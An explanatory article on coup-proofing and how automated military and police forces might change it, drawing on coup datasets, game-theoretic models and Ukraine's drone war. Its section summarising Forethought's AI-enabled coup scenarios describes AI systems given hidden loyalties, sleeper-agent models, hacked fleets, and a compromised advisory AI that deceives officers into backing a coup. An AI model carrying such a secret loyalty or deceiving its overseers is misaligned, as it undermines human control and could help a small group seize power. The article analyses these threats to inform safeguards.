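# Coup-proofing when armies and police are automated

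## How coups succeed and how rulers try to prevent them

A coup, or *coup d'état*, is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting ruler by force or the threat of it. Most coups end within days, and most are bloodless. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for anything a ruler does to the security forces to make a coup less likely to happen or succeed. To protect themselves from coups, rulers have kept private guards, moved officers from post to post, favoured their own relatives and placed party agents beside commanders.

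Automation is relevant to all these habits. In an automated force, machines run by software do most of what soldiers or police officers did, whether or not a person approves each use of force. Such a force might make it easier for whoever controls the software to seize power, or for a government to stop them. But the evidence on coups comes from human forces, and claims about automated ones rest mostly on argument and analogy.

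### What counts as a coup

The definition most scholars now use comes from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, require an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. The details decide a good many cases:

- The target must be the chief executive. When Nepalese police rose against their officers over poor rations, that was a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister.
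- The plotters must come from inside the state, though they need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed for want of support in the army. The Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 was an invasion.
- Someone must make a visible move for power. Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, and Powell and Thyne leave the episode out, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression.

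This last rule affects how to read the evidence on coup-proofing, because the count leaves out real conspiracies that a ruler's informers break up before anyone leaves barracks.

A mutiny can be hard to distinguish from a coup, even with a definition. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the airport in the capital, Niamey. The Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) takes its title from the question of what they were attempting. Powell and Thyne have provisionally recorded the attack as a coup attempt in their data.

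Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him out of office for three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, since nobody can establish what plotters wanted.

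In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a ruler seizes powers the law denies him. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list of candidate coups because the leader himself had carried them out. Qi (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counted one kind of self-coup, in which a leader refuses to hand over power when the rules require it. There were 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024, and 87 succeeded. A ruler whose self-coup fails tends to face milder consequences than a failed coup plotter. A force that obeys the ruler whatever he orders protects him from a coup but also makes a self-coup easier for him.

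### How many there have been

Powell and Thyne began with 14 earlier lists of coups and threw out about 800 alleged cases that they could not verify or that did not fit their definition. They counted 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, almost exactly half of them successful. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then declined, with smaller rises in the mid-1970s and early 1990s.

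Later counts from the same data give almost the same success rate. Qi counts 491 attempts up to 2024. Aya and Tucker (2026), in *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, used the entries from 1970 to 2023. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, an alternative dataset at the University of Illinois, records far more failed attempts and separately lists 281 conspiracies.

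| Count | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups, Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Coups, same data, in Qi | 1950–2024 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Coups, same data, in Aya and Tucker | 1970–2023 | 308 | 148 | 48% |
| Coups, Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Self-coups by overstaying, Qi | 1945–2024 | 110 | 87 | 79% |

Since 2020 coups have clustered in Africa. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) lists ten successes: two in Mali (2020 and 2021), two in Burkina Faso (both 2022), and one each in Guinea and Sudan (2021), Niger and Gabon (2023), and Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau (2025). Powell's list, in Index on Censorship, adds a success in Chad in 2021 and five failures between 2021 and 2023: two in Sudan and one each in Niger, Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe. Attempts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024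 and Benin in 2025 also failed, according to Africa Defense Forum, and so did the August 2026 attempt in Niger. In total, 11 of 19 African attempts succeeded, slightly above the long-run rate of half, but there are too few cases for the difference to mean much. Outside Africa, Myanmar's army took power in 2021.

There is still no firm worldwide coup total as of 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (July 2026), Cecily Brewer put the total since 1950 at more than 490, and Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions to their data.

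### Why a few battalions can be enough

Plotters rarely command more than a fraction of the army. Five colonels led the Malian coup of 2020, and members of the presidential guard overthrew Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023. The rest of the army is usually far stronger and could crush the plotters if it acted together, but most of it does not act until the outcome looks clear.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each player mainly wants to do what the others do. Officers cannot easily tell who is winning during a coup, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's review, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. They also dread starting a civil war inside their own army. So they try to join whichever side they expect their colleagues to take. In Singh's account, firepower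 and popularity matter much less than the belief that one side is bound to win.

A simple calculation shows how strong the pull towards waiting is. Suppose that a battalion commander learns at dawn that rebel troops have surrounded the palace. If he joins them and the coup succeeds, he gains *b*: a promotion, perhaps, or a ministry. If he joins and it fails, he loses *c*, which may mean prison, exile or death. Staying in barracks pays 0. If *p* is the chance of success as he judges it, joining is worth on average

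*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

and that is more than 0 only when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 3, failure hurts the commander three times as much as success rewards him, and the threshold is 75%. At a 60% chance of success he expects to lose 0.6 by joining, and at 80% he expects to gain 0.2. Even if he despises the president and thinks the coup will probably succeed, he will stay in barracks if he puts its chances below 75%. An officer considering whether to fight for the president faces a similar calculation, since he risks punishment if the plotters win. This is why most garrisons take no action on the morning of a coup.

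The weakest assumption here is that staying out pays 0. Both the plotters and the ruler can change that payoff. If the plotters will punish everyone who didn't help them if they win, at a cost of *d* to each, the threshold drops to *c* / (*b* + *c* + *d*), which is 50% if *d* is 2. If instead the ruler already plans to dismiss the commander, so that staying out costs him *s* whatever happens, the threshold is (*c* − *s*) / (*b* + *c*), which is 50% if *s* is 1. Idi Amin was in roughly the second position in 1971, when he overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda, who was trying to take away his command.

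The commander's estimate of *p* depends in turn on what he expects other commanders to do. Suppose ten battalions are stationed around a capital, and the chance of success equals the share of them that back the coup. With a threshold of 75%, each commander joins only if he expects at least eight of the ten, including his own, to do so. If all of them expect the others to stay out, they all stay out, and a plot with two battalions fails. If they all expect the others to join, they all join, and the same plot succeeds, perhaps without a shot, even though the weapons, grievances and men are the same.

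### Why plotters go for the broadcaster

Plotters therefore have to change what many officers believe at the same time, and make sure each knows the others have heard the same thing. Singh's argument draws on work about common knowledge, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A telephone call can persuade one colonel that the coup is winning, but he can't be sure what a colonel across the city has heard. A statement on national radio reaches both, and each can assume that the other was listening.

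Where the announcement comes from is evidence too. If rebels are reading communiqués on the state channel at seven in the morning, nobody loyal to the president has retaken the building. Singh calls the whole manoeuvre "making a fact", and the reviewer for Australian Outlook describes it as a bluff in which the plotters lead senior officers to believe that most of the army has already joined them. Enough officers then join to make the claim true.

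Recent coup announcements fit this pattern. In November 2025 officers in Guinea-Bissau declared that they had "total control" of the country and commanded every branch of the armed forces, so an officer who believed them would have seen no one left to rally to. In Benin the following month, soldiers announced that they had ousted President Patrice Talon, but his entourage quickly replied that he was safe and that the army was regaining control. Nigeria's air force and regional troops then intervened, and the attempt collapsed. Such a broadcast works only while no one can convincingly contradict it. Foreign governments can also affect the outcome. Brewer warns that if Washington declares a coup too early, it may turn a shaky attempt into a successful one.

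Rank matters for the same reason. Singh sorted coups by whether their leaders came from the top, middle or bottom of the military, and found that coups led from higher ranks were more likely to succeed. A chief of staff can call together commanders who are used to obeying and speak as though the matter were settled. A colonel has to create the same impression with his own troops and a radio station. Sergeants and lieutenants must first overcome their own superiors, and few generals will expect the rest of the army to follow a lieutenant. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identified the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020. Senior officers were the largest group, but middle and junior ranks still led a substantial share.

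In Niger in 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani used the presidential guard, which he commanded, to take power. In August 2026 junior officers and frontline soldiers rebelled against him and fought loyal troops across Niamey for several hours. According to Janes, a defence intelligence company, the presidential guard's loyalty and the intervention of Africa Corps, a Russian force, helped defeat them. The winning side had the advantage in both rank and firepower each time, so the two episodes don't show whether Singh's explanation is better than the cruder one that the stronger side near the palace wins.

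### What a success rate of one-half tells us

About half of the coups in the table succeed. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that this rate measures how much risk plotters will accept, and is little evidence of how strong regimes are compared with their plotters. In his model, plotters wait and move as soon as the odds justify the risk of hanging. In the notation above, they launch when *p* reaches *c* / (*b* + *c*), so they succeed about half the time if *b* equals *c*. That may well be true of some plotters, since the possible gains range from control of the country for a coup's leader to perhaps a promotion for a commander who follows him.

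Qi reaches a similar view from the data. Coup attempts took place in only about 4% of more than 12,000 country-years, yet half succeeded, which suggests that plotters choose their moments with care. Capozza's theoretical model assumes that plotters judge their chances accurately. If it is even roughly right, effective coup-proofing should mainly reduce the number of attempts, and a study that looks only at the share of attempts that succeed would miss much of the effect.

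### The ruler's methods

A ruler can influence any of the factors a commander weighs when deciding whether to join a coup. Some methods change what the commander would gain or lose by joining. Others make it harder for officers to find out what their colleagues intend, so they cannot form a shared expectation of success. The rest lower the actual chance that a coup succeeds.

Methods that act on motive:

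- Good pay and privileges give officers more to lose. Janes counts larger and more regular pay among the changes that would lower the risk of another attempt in Niger.
- Ethnic stacking means filling the officer corps or key units with members of the ruler's own group, who expect to fall with him.
- Loyalty vetting screens officers for attachment to the ruler before he promotes them. Tchiani has raised officers with personal ties to him to sensitive posts.
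- Harsh punishment of failed plotters raises *c*.

Methods that act on the ability to coordinate:

- Rotation moves officers between posts before they can build a circle of colleagues who trust one another.
- Purges remove, by dismissal, arrest or worse, the officers whom others would follow.
- Political commissars are officers who answer to the ruling party and share or check the commander's authority, so that he cannot easily plot or move his unit unobserved.
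- Informers make it dangerous to sound out a colleague at all.
- Guards on the broadcaster, and control of the telephone network, deny plotters the means to announce a victory.

Methods that act on the chance of success:

- Counterbalancing means keeping armed forces outside the regular army's command so that they can resist it. Each such force, a presidential guard or a militarized police for example, is a counterweight; De Bruin (2021) finds that counterweights make coups less likely to succeed but can provoke new attempts.
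- Distance helps: a ruler can station the army's heavy units far from the capital, or keep their ammunition under separate control.
- Locks and shared authority keep the most dangerous weapons from any single officer. A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code held elsewhere, and a two-person rule forbids anyone to act alone on a critical system.
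- Foreign troops can step in when the ruler's own will not, as Africa Corps did in Niger.

The methods interfere with one another. A purge breaks up one conspiracy but gives every officer who expects to be next a reason to start another, as Amin did. Counterweights create the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, as Tchiani's guard overthrew Bazoum.

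Automation casts the most doubt on the middle group of methods. Rotation, commissars and informers all work because a plotter must win over other people, who may refuse, hesitate or report him. Machines have no careers to protect and do not wait to see who is winning, so a plotter who controls their software may need far fewer accomplices. Rulers could adapt the old precautions by dividing the software among several suppliers (the companies or state bodies that build, update or host it) or by vetting engineers as they once vetted colonels. How well these measures would work has to be judged by analogy with the old ones, and the analogy depends on which people an automated force still needs.

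## The people an automated force still depends on

At the end of 2026, almost every armed drone and ground robot in use had at least one person steering it or choosing its target. An operator in a cellar several kilometres from the fighting can refuse an order or change sides, much as an infantryman can. Most of the evidence about the machines comes from the war in Ukraine. There is no known case of a coup by an automated force, so what people would do with the machines in a coup is a matter of argument.

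### How far automation had gone by late 2026

A person steers a remotely piloted weapon from launch to strike. Other weapons carry software that recognises and follows targets, while a person picks or approves the target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets using its sensors, without human input. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever switches on such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

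Soldiers still usually pilot military drones and robots remotely. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade overran Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi without a single Ukrainian on the battlefield, according to *War by Other Means* (Severini 2026). Soldiers elsewhere piloted dozens of machines, including ground vehicles with machine-gun turrets. President Volodymyr Zelensky nevertheless claimed in April 2026 that drones and ground robots alone had captured a Russian position for the first time. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of that year, about 240 a day, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

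Much of this work is transport. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says its ground robots have moved 3,300 tonnes of supplies and that unmanned systems account for 90% of its evacuations from the front line, according to London Business News' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*. Ground robots that navigate on their own are newer. As late as December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* presented a combat test of such navigation as a world first.

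Targeting software spread because of jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. Ukrainian firms sell modules, some for as little as $50, that keep a drone on a target after its pilot has chosen it. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that this guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, The Decoder reports. In 2024 Ukraine's forces bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones the country produced.

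A drone that completes its attack by itself may still need a crew. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a strike by one such drone, the Ukrainian Bumblebee. One soldier flew it while a second confirmed the target by comparing the camera picture with a map. The pilot then flipped a switch, and the drone dived, lost contact with both men and still hit the building. The strike took two people, not counting whoever flew a second drone that filmed it. Public figures on crew sizes are too scarce to give a reliable average.

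Experts disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons have already been used in combat. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical to decisions to attack. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard speaks of "task-level autonomy". Severini, however, writes that both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones and that these have killed people.

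The best-documented candidate for a fully autonomous weapon used in combat is Russia's V2U drone. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts found a small computer for AI software in captured V2Us, and that those recovered in late 2025 lacked the external communications equipment an operator would need. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS has since concluded that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, as she discusses in The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody steered the drones after launch, though someone may still have chosen the target area beforehand.

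Automating a whole force would also take software that does the work of a headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes software that would assign tasks to drones, track hundreds or thousands of them, and eventually choose targets and weapons. This software matters more for a coup than any single weapon, because it would let one person direct machines that now need many crews. No entire army appears to be automated yet, though some Ukrainian units come close for particular tasks.

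There is much less public evidence about police than about armies. Police mainly use software to watch and identify people, and there is little public sign that any force lets machines use violence on their own. In 2016, Dallas officers killed a gunman with an explosive charge on a robot, but a person steered the robot by remote control.

No dedicated treaty limits autonomous weapons. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed on two more years of work towards an international instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For now, each government largely decides how many people to keep between an order and a strike.

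### From the ruler's order to the machine

Suppose a president orders an automated brigade to clear the square in front of parliament. The order goes to a commander, who turns it into a mission for particular machines. Operators launch them and, if the design requires it, approve their targets. A network carries commands out and camera images back. Before any of this, maintainers have to charge, arm and repair the machines, and a supplier has to write their software.

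Someone also has to sign each new version of that software. The signer runs the software through a calculation that uses a secret number, the private key, and attaches the result as a signature. Every machine stores a matching public key, which it uses to check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the software since. It installs only software that passes. This stops outsiders from installing their own software, but it gives great power to whoever holds the private key, because every machine with the matching key will install what he signs.

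| Who | How they could stop the order | How they could turn the force to another use | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Declines to pass it on | Sends the machines somewhere else | His own units |
| Operator | Does not launch, or breaks off the attack | Picks a different target | One machine or a few |
| Maintainer | Leaves machines uncharged or unarmed | Tampers with machines in his depot | One depot |
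| Network provider | Cuts the link | Passes on forged commands, if the machines do not check who sent them | Every machine that needs the link |
| Signer of updates | Signs an update that disables the machines | Signs one that changes whose orders they accept | Every machine with the matching key |
| Supplier | Withdraws hosting or support | Builds in a hidden loyalty | Every machine it has supplied |
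| Intruder | Jams or disables machines | Gives orders under a stolen identity | As far as the flaw or stolen password extends |

An intruder can take the place of anyone else in the table. An intruder with a commander's password can give orders as that commander, and one with the signing key can rewrite the software of the whole fleet.

Network providers have already used their leverage over militaries. Severini recounts that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, refused to let Ukraine use it in waters off Crimea. During the recent war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription used to control unmanned munitions, and the cost of each drone doubled.

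Software suppliers seem to have less immediate power. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon software programme for planning and targeting, in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. Anthropic, whose AI model later became part of Maven, had a legal dispute with the US Department of War over autonomous weapons, yet American forces kept using the model in their strikes on Iran. Severini stresses that such software is hard to modify or replace without its developers. That gives a supplier leverage over a period of months, but in a coup that lasts a few days, its refusal would matter only if it could switch the software off at once, for example because the software ran on the supplier's computers.

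Armies adopt autonomy to defeat enemy jamming, but it also removes the people between commander and weapon who could stop an unlawful order at the last moment. Ukrainian crews value the Bumblebee drone because it carries on after losing contact with them, though nobody can call it back once that happens. If a V2U drone carries no radio, its operator cannot influence it after launch, and a network provider cannot influence it at all.

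### Why automation may need more people

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023) doubts that machines can simply replace soldiers. He draws on the economics of AI, in which machine learning produces predictions by using stored information to fill in what is missing. Good decisions also need reliable data and human judgement. A forecast can give the chance of rain, for example, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Data and judgement therefore become more valuable as prediction becomes easier.

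Companies can supply data and judgement because they work within stable institutions, with shared standards and agreed goals. Both are harder to supply in war, because the enemy changes his behaviour on purpose, each war differs from the last, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay concludes that an army which adopts AI becomes "more reliant on people, not less", because it needs more staff to gather data, repair systems and settle disputes about their use. He thinks fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible.

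His historical evidence comes from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for automated missile defence. Parnas argued that nobody could make such software reliable without testing it in a real war. Military software that worked had become reliable only through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

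This argument is weaker for coups than for wars, because a plotter needs his machines to hold only a few buildings, in a city he knows, for a few days, against opponents who have had no time to adapt. Lindsay himself expects AI to work best in surveillance, censorship and internal security, provided that the members of a regime agree on what the regime needs to survive. They may agree when a ruler uses machines against protesters, but that agreement breaks down in a coup, when the people who run the machines may disagree about whose orders count.

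It also matters which people remain. A rifleman can immediately refuse to fire, and everyone near him sees it. If engineers stop work, the effect may not show until faults accumulate and data becomes outdated, perhaps weeks after a coup is over. An automated force could employ more people than a human one and still have few who could stop it during a coup.

### What soldiers can refuse

A ruler who depends on human soldiers can fall when they won't use force against protesters, as the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt showed in 2011. In Tunisia the police shot protesters, but the army did not join in, and President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January. Accounts differ on whether the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused a direct order to fire. In Egypt the army announced on 31 January that it would not use force against the protesters. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February,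 and a council of generals took power.

In Syria many thousands of soldiers deserted or joined the rebels, but mostly alone or in small groups. Some defectors said that officers had shot soldiers who would not fire on crowds. The units Bashar al-Assad relied on most stayed with him, and he held on until December 2024. The three countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it suggests that rulers fall when whole armies or their commanders refuse orders, and that isolated soldiers can do much less. As happened in Egypt, generals who will not protect a ruler may also replace him.

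Heather Roff applied this idea to machines in a 2016 post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. In the theory she uses, rulers survive by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support they need. This coalition includes those who carry out the ruler's violence, who want pay and status and may change their minds. A ruler who uses machines for that work doesn't have to pay these people or fear them. He could also use the machines to frighten other coalition members whom he would otherwise have to reward.

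Roff considers the objection that rulers will always need officials, and officials always want something. She replies that every system of oppression so far has relied on human beings to terrorise others, so past experience may be a poor guide. She grants that people might eventually rise up, and that much depends on a regime's wealth and technical skill. She does not test the idea, and could not have done so in 2016.

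Automation could have the same effect even if a government adopts it only to save money or keep up with a rival state. A government that harms too much of the population it recruits from risks its forces overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. Soldiers and police officers also use their discretion and sometimes ignore orders. Both limits on the government weaken as machines replace people.

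Remotely piloted forces are an intermediate case, and the most relevant one for now. A reader who replied to Roff pointed out that riot-control robots might still need many human operators, but that a ruler could supervise these far more closely than soldiers. The operators would leave digital records of everything they did, and they could work unarmed in a few buildings, guarded by a small number of armed loyalists. The ruler would get the control that Syrian officers achieved by standing behind their men, but much more easily. Protesters would also find it harder to win over the people sent to stop them. In Cairo they climbed onto tanks and talked to the crews, which they could not do with an operator in another city.

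These are attractions for a ruler who fears his officers. But the danger to him then comes from the people in the table with the widest reach, and there are far fewer of them.

### How small a plot could be

Secrecy gets harder with every person a plotter has to approach. Suppose that each of them reports the plot with probability *r* and that each decides independently. The chance that none of *n* people reports it is

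(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance (*r*) of revealing the plot, a plot that needs 50 people has a 7.7% chance of staying secret (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077), compared with 77% for one that needs five. The plot in the earlier example needed eight of the ten battalions around a capital. If a single software update reaches eight automated battalions, the plotter does not have to convince their commanders.

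The figure of 5% is only an illustration. Nobody has a good estimate of the true rate, since the conspiracies in the Cline Center's list are the ones that came to light. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk, that each person has only one occasion to do so, that everyone who does not report the plot joins it, and that a single report ends it. Changing the assumptions changes the odds a great deal:

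| Assumption | 50 people needed | 5 people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reports with probability 5% | 7.7% | 77% |
| Plotters approach only close friends, who report with probability 1% | 61% | 95% |
| Half of those approached decline but keep quiet, so plotters must approach twice as many | 0.6% | 60% |
| In half of all armies nobody would report; in the rest each person does so with probability 10% | 50% | 80% |
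| Each has a fresh 5% chance of reporting every month for ten months | almost 0% | 7.7% |

Trust and shared grievances make large plots much safer than the simple calculation implies. In the divided armies, the average reporting rate is still 5%, but a plot of 50 survives half the time because nobody talks in a sufficiently discontented army. This helps explain how human officers manage to organise coups.

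Even a small plot is more likely to leak the longer it takes. Hiding a disposition in military software and waiting for the army to deploy it could take many months. If each person has the same chance of leaking the plot in any given month, five people who must keep quiet for ten months face the same odds as 50 who must keep quiet for one.

People outside the plot may also notice it. Software systems can record who changed what, and if a reviewer has an even chance of spotting the change, the five plotters' chance of secrecy falls from 77% to 39%. The plot also needs particular people, such as the holder of a signing key, who is likely to be among the most closely watched people in the force if the controls on engineers are sensible. If AI systems did the technical work, however, the plotter might not have to approach anyone. The formula would then give a 100% chance of secrecy, and only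 records and reviewers could expose him.

### Four ways to seize power with military AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the prospect of a plot with almost no accomplices. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking, which they stress is far beyond the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025. They describe four ways someone could use military AI to seize power. None requires a fully automated army, because a few battalions have often been enough for a coup.

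In a flawed command structure, designers make the machines obey a single person. A head of state has a respectable reason to ask for this because he is often the formal commander-in-chief. Designers may also train machines to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and a government may deploy them in a crisis before anyone does. Davidson and his colleagues note that military AI in 2025 only followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for legality. Obedience therefore needs no new invention, but machines cannot yet replace soldiers in large numbers. Designers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders, though commanders may not trust a machine's legal judgement.

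A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its stated principal. The head of an AI company might have obedient AI systems build one into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors until some of them controlled weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real aims until a chosen moment. But researchers at Forethought judged that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to insert unnoticed into a prominent system. This route therefore needs better concealment than existed in 2025, AI that does most of the work of building AI, and armies that deploy the results. Much would also depend on whether auditors' detection methods improve as fast as concealment does.

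Seizing an automated force by hacking requires a large advantage in cyber capabilities over the defenders. The attacker would have to break into many systems at once, disable some and take control of the rest. Shared software would help, because one flaw might give access to most of the fleet. Armed forces are already vulnerable to hackers, but Davidson and his colleagues found in 2025 that they had too few autonomous machines for an attacker to take over. The figures from Ukraine suggest that this is still true. An intruder who seized a fleet of remotely piloted drones would also need to find pilots for them.

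The last possibility is a rapid, secret build-up of a private force. It does not depend on what the army has deployed, but it needs the most new technology. Raising an army today takes thousands of workers and is impossible to hide. A company head or president would need both AI that could design weapons and robots that could manufacture them, with almost no human staff. No one has either at close to the scale required.

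Lindsay's doubts about robot armies apply most to the secret build-up scenario, which requires a new force to work the first time with few people to repair it. They apply less to the scenario of a flawed command structure, in which the ruler inherits machines that the army has already tested and maintained.

Armed forces also vet what they buy. Forethought expects them to be careful, but thinks rivalry with other states will push them to hurry. That rivalry also gives them a reason to look for hidden flaws, because a foreign enemy could exploit them too. Generals have their own reasons to oppose machines that take orders directly from the president.

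Singh's account of coups as coordination games raises another doubt. Even if machines surround the palace, the human units elsewhere still have to decide whom to support. Davidson and his colleagues describe a way for plotters to win those units over without robots. Officers might come to rely on one AI system for advice, and plotters who hacked it could have it tell all of them at once that the army already backed the coup. This would serve the same purpose as a dawn radio broadcast, but each officer would get the message in private, and loyal officers could not counter it by retaking a radio station.

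Hacking and the secret build-up also depend on one group having far better AI than everyone else. If several companies and governments have systems of similar strength, defenders can search for the same flaws and notice unusual factories or purchases. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when a single project leads, but still sees a serious risk with several, because a head of state or company executive could misuse their position in any of them.

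## Parallel security forces

Counterbalancing is one of the most common defences against a plot in the army. Everything known about it comes from human guards, so predictions about automated guards have to start from what human guards do and why.

### How a counterweight resists a coup

A counterweight's crucial feature is its separate chain of command, De Bruin explains in *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, a Hamilton College interview. The force answers to the interior ministry or to the ruler himself. It usually has its own recruits, often from the ruler's tribe, region or party, and is based near the places that plotters need to seize.

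Suppose the army's chief of staff has joined a plot, and two battalions set out for the palace and the radio station. He orders every garrison to stay in barracks, but the palace guard ignores him because he is not its commander. The rebel officers want to win the guards over, but the guards come from other places and have served in other units, so few rebels know any guards they could call. Because the guards are already at the palace gate, the rebels must either shoot their way in or stop.

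The guard can protect the ruler without winning this fight. If it holds out until mid-morning, the ruler can call other garrisons and speak on the radio, and commanders waiting to see who will win have reason to doubt the plotters.

### Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, compared three Middle Eastern regimes that had survived wars and internal enemies. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argues that a parallel army can be smaller than the regular one and need not be able to win a civil war. It only has to engage, and perhaps defeat, disloyal troops near the few places that matter. But it needs the same kind of weapons as the army, so that regular officers take it into account, and its soldiers must believe that they could face army units. His figures are for 1998:

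| Country | Regular ground forces | Parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9 brigades | National Guard, 8 brigades; Royal Guard, 1 regiment |
| Iraq | 18 divisions | Republican Guard, 6 divisions; Special Republican Guard, 4 brigades; special forces, 2 brigades |
| Syria | 9 divisions | Republican Guard, 1 division; special forces, 1 division |

The Saudi National Guard draws on tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, when some of his warriors revolted in 1929. The regular army recruits heavily from a different region, the Hejaz in the west. In the 1970s the government decided to station the army in new military cities near the borders, with the National Guard's main garrisons between them and the capital. The air force often restricts fuel on training flights, which limits how far its pilots can fly.

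Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's Republican Guard with members of the ruling Baath Party and, increasingly, men from his home town, Tikrit. The guard was no bigger than a large brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. But he needed good troops at the front, and the guard eventually grew to 28 brigades, far more than Tikrit could fill. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply the 10,000 ordinary soldiers of one division, even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves. The guard therefore took in college students and capable soldiers from many backgrounds. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam formed the Special Republican Guard from men he considered more reliable, partly to protect himself from the ordinary Republican Guard.

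In Syria, a counterweight force became a threat to the president it was meant to protect. President Hafez al-Assad had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defence Companies, which by 1982 had four brigades and priority for the newest tanks. When Hafez fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. On the night of 26 February 1984 the special forces and the Republican Guard deployed in Damascus, and on 30 March Rifaat sent in his own troops. Meanwhile the sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Rifaat backed down after the brothers met, and later went into exile in Geneva. Hafez kept power because he had other counterweights, and because some of Rifaat's soldiers had loyalties that Rifaat could not override.

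All three regimes were still in power when Quinlivan wrote, so his cases cannot show how often counterbalancing fails. Two have since fallen, though not to their own officers, the threat that counterweights guard against. A foreign invasion toppled Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Hafez's son Bashar in 2024. Syria's parallel units did much of the early fighting in the civil war that began in 2011, and Middle East Eye credits the wider system with the absence of any serious coup attempt, even when Bashar had lost more than half the country.

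### Do counterweights prevent coups?

De Bruin explained in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that many earlier studies looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept them there. To avoid this problem, she used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and the memoirs of coup participants, to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years, and where it was deployed. She then combined statistical analysis of these records with case studies of individual coups.

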